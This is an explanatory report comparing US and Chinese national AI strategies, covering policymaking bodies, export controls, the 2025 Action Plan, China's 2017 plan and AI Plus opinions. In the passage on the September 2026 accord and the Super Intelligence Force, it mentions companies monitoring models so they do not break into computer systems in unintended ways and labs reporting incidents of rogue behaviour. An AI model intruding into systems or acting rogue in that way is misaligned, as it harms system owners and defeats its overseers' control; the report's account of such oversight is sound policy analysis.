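# US and Chinese national AI strategies and how each government views the other's frontier development

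## Background: the governments, the companies and the chips

The United States and China are home to nearly all the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Hugging Face's *China's AI Policies* (2026), a draft comparison from a company that hosts openly published models, describes them as the two most influential centres of AI development, with comparable ambitions. Each government has an official AI strategy that rests partly on assumptions about how good the other country's models are, how fast they are improving, and what its leaders want them for. What a government writes in a strategy can differ from what its officials believe, and both can differ from what it does, so it matters who writes each kind of document in each country and whom it binds.

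### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The group changes every few months. In mid-2026 the trade publication TechTarget cited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples. American officials also use a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model whose hacking ability passes a set threshold. Under a June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass it, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

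A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that calculates with them. To train it, a developer has it repeatedly predict the next token, or fragment of text, and adjusts the weights a little after each error. In later rounds, the developer rewards it for useful answers or solved problems. When the finished model runs, the program takes a user's text and produces a reply one token at a time, without changing the weights.

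Training and running a model both use compute, meaning processing power. By a common rule of thumb, the main stage of training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. One chip doing 400 trillion operations a second would need about 950 years to complete them, and ten thousand such chips would need five weeks. Running the model takes roughly 2 × N operations per token, which is little for one answer, but the total grows with every user and with every page of intermediate reasoning the model generates before it replies. A country short of chips must therefore train smaller models, wait longer, serve fewer people or find methods that use less compute.

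Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. At one byte per weight, 2 trillion weights fit on a two-terabyte disk, though running the model at a useful speed takes a rack of expensive chips. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets users send text over the internet and receive answers. The developer can then log requests, refuse some of them, or cut a customer off. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, which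 would have been pointless if the weights had been public.

Most of the leading American developers sell access to their models and keep their best weights private. Chinese developers more often publish theirs. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits this practice with much of their trust and adoption abroad, though at some cost in revenue. The difference does not reflect settled national policy, since the American AI plan of July 2025 called for more open-weight models, as Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) noted.

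### Who builds the models and the chips

In late 2026 the leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, all named in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). All of these developers are companies rather than state laboratories. Hugging Face finds that the Chinese industry is less concentrated than the American one and that China's central government does more to coordinate it.

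The chips come from a short chain of firms, several of which have no real substitute. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the processors on which developers train and run frontier models, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside each processor supply it with model weights fast enough to prevent idle time. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. US-led restrictions keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, so SMIC works without them.

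### Who makes policy in Washington

The president sets the direction, and his Office of Science and Technology Policy does much of the drafting. David Sacks, a technology investor, held the informal post of "AI czar" until he stepped down in 2026. On 4 October Trump gave the post to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and also chose him to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Five days earlier Trump had ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of AI in documents other than statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), so the phrase does not necessarily mean a machine beyond human ability in an American paper of late 2026. The Force also includes the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel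 office, as well as the Pentagon's technology chief. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the announcement reproduced in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The Force's report on AI risks and the federal role is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

The National Security Council brings together the departments of defence, state and others under the national security adviser, Marco Rubio, who is also secretary of state. The Commerce Department, not the council, writes export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale or transfer of listed goods, software or technology abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 7 October 2022, according to BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. BIS also keeps the Entity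 List, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not ship specified items without a licence. Other agencies comment on draft rules before publication, and a draft can be withdrawn at that stage. Commerce withdrew one on AI chip exports in March 2026, about two weeks after its review began. A former official quoted in CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* attributed the withdrawal to disagreement inside the administration.

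A dispute in November 2026 showed how much it matters which department drafts export restrictions. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained in public that his department, State and Defense had for months wanted to list Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. "Commerce has the pen," he said, as quoted in Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Megaspeed has said there is no evidence of such exports. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* summarises Axios reporting that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion at least three times that year while Commerce held back. That account rests on unnamed officials in the middle of a quarrel, and a Commerce spokeswoman denied part of it. If it is right, Trump's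 approval was not enough to put the action into effect.

Treasury is new to AI policy. Bessent took up AI after banks warned that advanced models could leave payment systems open to attack (Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*). In April he met bank chiefs and the chair of the Federal Reserve about Anthropic's Mythos. The June executive order gave Treasury a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats, and the lawyers Austin and Barsky (2026) read it as raising both Treasury and the National Security Agency to central oversight roles. By November Bessent was pressing the White House for tighter chip rules and preparing for AI talks with Chinese officials, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026, *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*). He has described himself to Congress as "the person who manages the relationship with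 China on AI" (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is responsible for technical testing. It tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers before release, under voluntary agreements with the major developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces this process to the Biden administration.

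Congress writes the statutes the agencies rely on, but it has passed no law broadly regulating AI. It can also summon officials. Members of both parties demanded records or testimony over the Nvidia affair, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to a CBS report cited in Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

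### Who makes policy in Beijing

In China the Communist Party stands above the government. Xi Jinping leads it, with a Politburo of about two dozen members and, at its core, a Standing Committee of seven. Party commissions direct whole fields of policy, and some of them use a government body as their office. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues the major development plans. Below it, most of the detailed work falls to five bodies, whose roles Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, mapped after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026:

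| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning; computing infrastructure; leads AI Plus, the 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses, technical standards and testing |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Long-range research strategy and funding; office of the Party's science and technology commission |
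| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Export controls |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; office of the Party's cyberspace commission |

The balance of influence among them has shifted. In May 2016 four of the five, all but the commerce ministry, jointly issued an early AI plan, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists among the first national proposals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the science ministry took the lead after the State Council's larger plan of July 2017, and the CAC had only a marginal role. The CAC gained influence as it began to regulate recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan believes that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership, alarmed by the gap with the United States, asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though Beijing never announced that role. He warns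 that some of his account is informed speculation, because outsiders see little of the Chinese bureaucracy's internal politics. The NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key AI regulations since mid-2023, which is one piece of public evidence for his view of its role.

Bessent's usual counterpart is He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member who once ran the NDRC. Trump and Xi handle the largest matters themselves. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that they agreed in South Korea in autumn 2025 to ease some trade and technology controls for one year. They met three more times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

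### What force a document has

An American statute binds everyone it covers until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An agency rule also binds companies, with penalties, but only as far as a statute allows. That limit could matter for the chip rule of November 2026, which restricts remote access, meaning the use over a network of controlled chips in a data centre in another country. BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, and it had backed a bill to widen its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It then issued the rule under the existing 2018 statute, so whether the statute reaches that far is open to argument. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication and is open for comment afterwards.

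An executive order is an instruction from the president to his own agencies. It can use an existing statutory power but cannot create one, and the next president can revoke it. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government review of frontier models, and A&O Shearman points to a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models. A strategy paper such as the July 2025 plan has even less force because it is a statement to agencies of what the White House wants.

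Chinese planning starts with the Party. The Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, on 23 October 2025, according to Xinhua's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025). The recommendations are not law, but they have authority because the Party stands above the state. The government drew up its detailed outline "in accordance with" them, as the opening of EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* states. The legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the outline on 12 March 2026, according to China Daily (2026). It contains 20 numerical indicators, of which *China approves 2026–2030 blueprint to drive next phase of modernization* (Awan, 2026) counts eight as binding. Officials must meet the binding indicators, but a company cannot break the plan as it might break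 a regulation.

A State Council opinion, such as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, is a policy directive that formally ranks below legislation but still carries weight. Teaching slides from the University of Würzburg describe such documents as not law in form but treated as law in fact. Cui and Wan, in *When Do Chinese Subnational Governments Make Law?*, reach a similar view from a dataset on local lawmaking, finding that a directive's lack of legal force "rarely impedes enforcement". Their evidence covers provinces and cities, so it supports the point about Beijing only by analogy. The courts offer a limited check, because a party can ask a judge to review a directive only when contesting a government action based on it, as Horsley explains in *China’s central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*.

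Ministry rules are legislation, and they are usually titled "measures" or "provisions". The Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2020) notes that the State Council may use the same words for its own, higher-ranking regulations, so the title alone doesn't establish a document's rank. Chinese AI companies' binding obligations come through such ministry rules. Companies offering the public a chatbot that could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and file the model with the CAC, according to the privacy association IAPP. Even a draft can be partly binding. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed limits on AI exports and invited comments on the list for a month, but exporters had to start registering the listed technologies immediately, according to ChinaTalk.

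An American executive order can therefore sound stronger than it is for a private company, and a Chinese opinion weaker.

### Turning points, 2016 to 2026

- May 2016: Four Chinese agencies issue the "Internet Plus" AI plan.
- July 2017: The State Council issues the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
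- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan.
- August 2025: The State Council issues the AI Plus opinions.
- March 2026: The National People's Congress adopts the 15th Five-Year Plan.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi, meeting in Beijing, agree to start an AI dialogue.
- June 2026: Trump signs the executive order on voluntary review of frontier models.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents.
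- October 2026: China proposes export limits on advanced AI models.
- November 2026: BIS issues its rule on remote access to chips.

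## The American strategy: lead at the frontier and export American AI

The United States has set out its AI strategy in a decade of reports and presidential orders, of which the central document is the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Nearly all of them aim for American companies to build the most capable AI in the world and for friendly countries to use it. Administrations have disagreed about what obligations developers have to the government and how much of the technology China may buy.

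### Before the Action Plan, 2016 to 2024

The Obama White House published its first AI reports in October 2016, mostly on research funding, jobs and fairness. China appeared chiefly in a count of scientific papers, because its researchers had overtaken Americans in publishing on deep learning. In February 2019 Trump signed the order behind the American AI Initiative, which gave AI priority in federal research budgets. The order also aimed to open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical AI technology from strategic competitors, so the combination of these two goals predates the present strategy. Congress then put the research effort into statute with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

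The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, put China at the centre of the US debate over AI strategy. In March 2021 it warned that the United States was unprepared to compete in the AI era and urged Washington to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests. That threshold is about eight times the compute needed to train a model of 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 pushed the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster, and made the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, AI companies' main contact for government testing.

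Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

### The case for a race

The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement from Trump, who calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Sacks, Rubio and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, signed the introduction, which argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. As of late 2026, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the home page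 of the government's SI.gov site, carries nearly the same sentence.

The argument is as much commercial as military. A country that runs its banks and hospitals on American chips and models trains its engineers on them and adopts their technical standards. The money it pays American companies funds the next generation of models. If those companies are slow to arrive, Chinese suppliers will sell to the same customers, who will find it expensive to switch later. On this view, a slow building permit in Virginia or an electricity shortage in Texas is a strategic problem because it delays the companies that the whole strategy depends on.

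The plan does not specify what winning would mean. Its recommendations, reproduced in the AGORA policy archive as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), never mention AGI. They call for America to have the most powerful systems and to lead in applying them. Much of the plan is about diffusion, though its title does not suggest this, and one passage identifies slow adoption by large organisations, rather than a shortage of models, as the bottleneck. A summary on the government's ai.gov site, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, attributes growth, jobs and scientific progress to the uses of technology.

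The recommendations name China in only three contexts: censorship in Chinese models, the growth of China's electricity grid, and Chinese influence in international bodies. Elsewhere they refer to "adversaries", "rivals" or "countries of concern". Although they treat AI development as a race, they contain no estimate of how good Chinese models are and no account of what China's leaders want from those models. Instead, they call for the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and CAISI to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects, and for the Pentagon to keep comparing how quickly American and rival security services adopt AI.

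### What agencies are to do

The first pillar, on innovation, starts with deregulation. The White House budget office is to work with every agency to review federal rules and repeal those that needlessly hinder AI. Agencies are also to restrict AI funding for states whose laws would make the money less effective, though the plan leaves states free to pass "prudent laws". The plan also calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations to check whether they burden AI companies.

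Other measures address political content in AI models. Agencies may buy large language models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and the standards institute NIST must remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. CAISI is to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the plan "unbalanced", according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. He welcomed its support for open models, evaluations and security, but thought the harm from blocking state laws and trying to regulate AI's truthfulness outweighed these benefits.

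The plan departs from earlier policy on open-weight models. Biden's order barely addressed them beyond including the largest in its testing requirement, as *The White House's plan for open models*, from the research newsletter Interconnects, points out. The plan favors them for practical reasons, since a start-up can adapt an open model without depending on its supplier, and a hospital or ministry can run one without sending sensitive data to another company. It also gives a strategic reason, that open models could become global standards in business and research, so America needs leading ones "founded on American values". Its modest measures include more shared computing for researchers, meetings to encourage small businesses to adopt open models, and a better financial market for computing time so that small companies can avoid long contracts. None of them pays anyone to train a model,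 and developers still decide whether to release weights.

The plan gives safety more space than its title suggests. It says that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and it proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to understand and control such systems. It also calls for the tests of frontier models that CAISI now runs. The stated reason is that America leads, so adversaries will probably soon have models with the same dangers. Testing American models therefore also helps forecast Chinese ability, if America does lead.

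The second pillar is about building infrastructure, above all power supply. American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid, and according to the plan, AI dominance depends on reversing this trend. The measures include lighter environmental review for data centres, federal land for them, and a halt to the early closure of power stations. New plants are to use reliable sources such as nuclear and geothermal energy. The pillar also covers chip factories, training for electricians, and data centres secure enough to withstand attack by the most capable foreign states. American AI infrastructure must contain no equipment or software from adversaries.

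Under the third pillar, which covers international policy, diplomats are to oppose "burdensome" AI rules and Chinese influence in bodies such as the United Nations and the International Telecommunication Union. The Commerce Department is to explore chips that can verify their own location, and to restrict exports of both chipmaking machines and their components. If allies sell China what Americans may not, the plan recommends tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The biosecurity section requires federally funded laboratories to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, which is one of the plan's few hard requirements.

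### What the administration has carried out

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan was released, covering ideological bias in government AI, permits for data centres and AI exports. Much of the plan was uncontroversial. According to the House Science Committee's charter for a January 2026 hearing on it, the plan overlapped heavily with a bipartisan House report, whose 89 recommendations also included more computing for researchers and better evaluations.

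The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order against state AI laws among the administration's achievements. The order went further than the plan by directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

Government testing of AI models also grew, although the administration had begun by abolishing Biden's testing requirement. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed officials. In May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to new models (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). The executive order of 2 June then let developers submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*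 (2026) describes this as similar to Biden's requirement, with the main difference that companies may decline. The order also makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, 2026).

How the review works is largely secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House went through the finished framework with leading developers on 4 August and had no plan to publish it. That week, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, covered complaints from smaller laboratories that they had to guess at the rules. In September, a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to release the text.

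The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, disputes that the scheme is voluntary. It cites the government's treatment of Anthropic, which had faced export controls on its models and, earlier, retaliation in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may well find it hard to refuse a government request. Still, pressure on one developer differs from a licensing law, under which a company would at least know the standard and could appeal.

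### Selling the stack

The "stack" is everything a customer needs to use AI: chips and data centres, models, applications and the security around them. Under the exports order of July 2025, a group of American companies combines these into one package for a foreign market and submits it to the Commerce Department. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the procedure. The order gave Commerce 90 days to set up the programme and companies 90 days from its public call to submit proposals, which must comply with export law. Commerce chooses among them in consultation with the State Department and the White House science office. A group under the secretary of state then coordinates federal loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance for the selected groups.

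The programme includes financing because a ministry buying its first large data centre may care more about loan terms than about getting the best chip, and Chinese state banks have long helped Chinese equipment makers sell on credit. The plan calls failing to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" that would send customers to America's rivals. The Commerce Department opened the programme in October 2025 by asking companies how it should define a package and choose the winners. Trump had already announced large AI deals with Gulf states in May 2025, two months before the plan.

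CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, sees a real change of method between the Biden and Trump administrations (CNAS, 2025). Biden relied heavily on controlling advanced chips and ended with a framework that limited access to them worldwide, which angered allies. Trump rescinded the framework, and his AI plan made promoting exports the official approach.

### The Genesis Mission, the security strategy and the Pentagon

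The plan mostly leaves building AI to companies, and the Genesis Mission is the largest exception. Trump launched it by an order on 24 November 2025. The order's text, Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), places America in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the effort with the Manhattan Project. The mission is a programme for applying AI to science, in line with the plan's emphasis on use. That is a narrower purpose than the comparison suggests, which is a secret government programme to build a superior machine. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the energy secretary is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a "closed-loop" platform. In such a loop, a model proposes an experiment, automated equipment runs it, and the model uses the results to propose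 the next one. Fifteen federal agencies are involved, according to SI.gov.

The National Security Strategy of December 2025 mentions AI only briefly, but it lists among America's core interests that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should lead the world. Its discussion of China is largely economic, which is consistent with the president's desire for a trade agreement with Xi.

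The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is far blunter. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force and set up seven lead projects, ranging from drone swarms to software agents for planning. He wanted the forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He also accepted that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, in which models do not reliably do what their users intend. AI contracts were to permit "any lawful use".

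That clause led to a public dispute. Anthropic refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. He and Trump gave agencies six months to stop using its tools. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that the legal fight was still under way after the launch of Mythos. The government was thus trying to exclude one of the three leading companies, even though its strategy relies on private companies to keep America ahead. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, with the mission of an "SI-First" military, but the office's programmes continued as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

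### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company undertakes four things, in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces:

- to monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they do not break into computer systems in unintended ways
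- to give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it independently
- to appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed

The accord created no legal duties. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. They did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness.

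Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to keep America in the lead and coordinate the government's dealings with companies and the public. Clayton had earlier called AI both an opportunity and a threat, and said that with such things "you better get your arms around it", according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that by mid-October the Force was telling laboratories to report incidents of rogue behaviour, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. He would know the model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar body for stockbrokers.

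Most recently, on 3 December, officials and the six signatories set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and its board committee should aim to have met. The Force's report is due just after those dates, so its members could see which companies have kept to the accord before recommending whether to make it law.

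### What three administrations kept and changed

| | Trump, 2017–2021 | Biden, 2021–2025 | Trump, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lead | Official goal from 2019 | Official goal, tied to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Official goal, now called "dominance" |
| Use by allies | Open foreign markets to American AI | Share AI with close allies, cap chips for many other countries | Sell complete packages with federal financing |
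| Safety duties of developers | None specific to frontier models | Mandatory reports on the largest models | Voluntary review and audits, under pressure |
| Regulation | Agencies told to avoid needless rules | Agencies told to write guidance and rules | Repeal of federal rules, lawsuits against state laws |
| Sales to China | Limits on particular companies, such as Huawei | Broad ban on advanced chips from October 2022 | Licences for some chips, tighter rules on other routes |

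The positions in the third column have changed since 2025. The administration has moved partway back towards Biden's position on safety duties, without conceding that he was right to make them compulsory. Sales to China have changed with the trade negotiations as well as the strategy, and are the hardest part to reconcile with the Action Plan, which calls for denying adversaries advanced AI compute.

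### Selling to everyone except one rival

The plan treats exporting American AI as compatible with denying it to China. The packages are for countries "willing to join America's AI alliance", each deal must meet American security requirements, and location checks and inspections are supposed to show that the chips stay where the buyer said they would. Exports also deny Huawei revenue and a foreign showcase, because a Gulf state that fills its data centres with Nvidia chips has less reason to buy Huawei's. By this reasoning, Biden's export limits helped Huawei sell abroad.

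Critics focus on the number of chips that leave the country, because each large sale abroad creates another site from which someone could smuggle chips or rent them out to a Chinese company. Members of Congress from both parties raised this concern when Trump announced the Gulf deals. There are few inspectors, and by the plan's own account, some countries with a high risk of diversion have no American export control officer. The Megaspeed affair gave critics a current example, though it remains unproven. The November 2026 rule on remote access also supports part of their case, since it restricts a route to American chips that every new foreign data centre widens.

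The plan seeks allies as customers but threatens them with tariffs if they do not copy American controls. After Commerce asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, an allied government deciding whether to run its tax office on American AI may reasonably ask whether Washington could switch it off. Chinese developers can address that concern by providing the model weights, which let the government run the model itself.

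How well the United States can sell AI abroad while denying it to China depends on the product. Officials can count chips and sometimes locate them, so with determined enforcement the United States could allow the sale of thousands to Abu Dhabi and keep most of them out of Chinese hands. API access is even easier to withdraw, at least from customers who don't hide their identities. Open weights can't be withdrawn once released. The plan is meant to make American open models a world standard, but any model good enough to become one will be on Chinese servers within hours of its release.

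## The Chinese strategy: apply AI widely and depend on no one

Chinese strategy starts from the possibility that a foreign government will cut off chips or software at any time, whereas the American plan assumes that other countries will buy American AI and that Washington can choose which of them may. China's strategy also reflects its economy, which has factories in almost every industry, plenty of data, an ageing population and, by its planners' own account, weak demand at home. Officials therefore expect the largest gains from AI to come from using it in existing industries. A machine-tool maker or a county hospital can get much of that gain from a model that is cheap and easy to adapt, even if it isn't the best in the world. Wide use should also bring developers customers, data and practical problems to solve, and so improve the next models.

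### The plan of 2017 and its targets

China's cabinet, the State Council, set the direction of the country's AI policy in July 2017 with its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" in which the major developed countries are all trying to take the lead, though the passage names no rival. It ranks China second in the world in papers and patents and ahead in speech and image recognition, but says the country has no major original results in basic theory, core algorithms or high-end chips, and far too few top researchers.

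The plan has three steps, each with a target size for the "core" AI industry and for the related industries it drives:

| Year | Core industry | Related industries | Standing of Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | In step with advanced world levels |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | World-leading in some technologies and applications |
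| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | World-leading overall, and the world's primary AI innovation centre |

China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. That is three times the government's target for 2025 and already above its target for 2030. However, the comparison depends on what officials count as core, and Xinhua doesn't define the term or give a figure for related industries.

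China's record on its technical goals is more mixed. It almost certainly had not caught up with the world's best in language models by 2020, since none of its companies had a competing product ready when ChatGPT appeared two years later. It appears to have met its goal of leading in some applications by 2025. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists run by DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang noted that robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, while only six American cities allowed commercial service. The same month, Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) reported that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on one widely used index.

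The plan also called for a first set of AI laws and security assessments by 2025. China had them by then, mostly as ministry rules, but had no general AI statute. China named high-end chips as a weakness in 2017 and did so again in the documents of 2025 and 2026.

### Two signals in 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, following one in October 2018. These sessions combine an expert's lecture with a speech by Xi. According to Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told members to "face disparities head-on" and concentrate on mastering high-end chips and foundational software, the operating systems and tools that models run on. He wanted both to be "autonomously controllable", so that Chinese companies could build, repair and improve them without anyone else's permission. He also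 wanted the effort to focus strongly on applications, with companies leading and the state helping through taxes, procurement and education.

Provincial leaders across China quickly declared their alignment with the speech, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*. Such declarations take little effort, but lower officials learn from them what their superiors will soon ask about.

Four months later, the State Council (2025) issued its AI Plus opinions. It wants AI deeply integrated into six fields by 2027: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, is to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

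The opinions do not define the rate. It could be a share of people, companies or devices sold, and the smart devices range from AI phones and computers to connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables. On the loosest reading, ordinary phone replacement would take China most of the way to 70 per cent. If seven companies in ten had to hand real work to software agents by the end of 2027, the target would be almost impossible to meet. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), which the government posted on its English site, also uses "penetration rate", a marketing term that can count users or units. Officials can therefore choose the measure later, so the figures are more useful for mobilising people than for judging results.

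Most of the document lists uses for AI. Some are predictable, such as design and testing in factories or assisted diagnosis in clinics. The State Council also encourages less predictable uses, including companionship apps, AI in public tenders, and models that identify which jobs are at risk so that investment can go where it creates new ones. The second half covers what these uses require, including domestic chips, very large computing clusters, better datasets, and sites where companies can test applications. Universities are to consider giving students course credit for contributions to open-source projects. State investors are to share risks and have a way to exit, which matters because an official who loses public money on a failed start-up may otherwise face an investigation.

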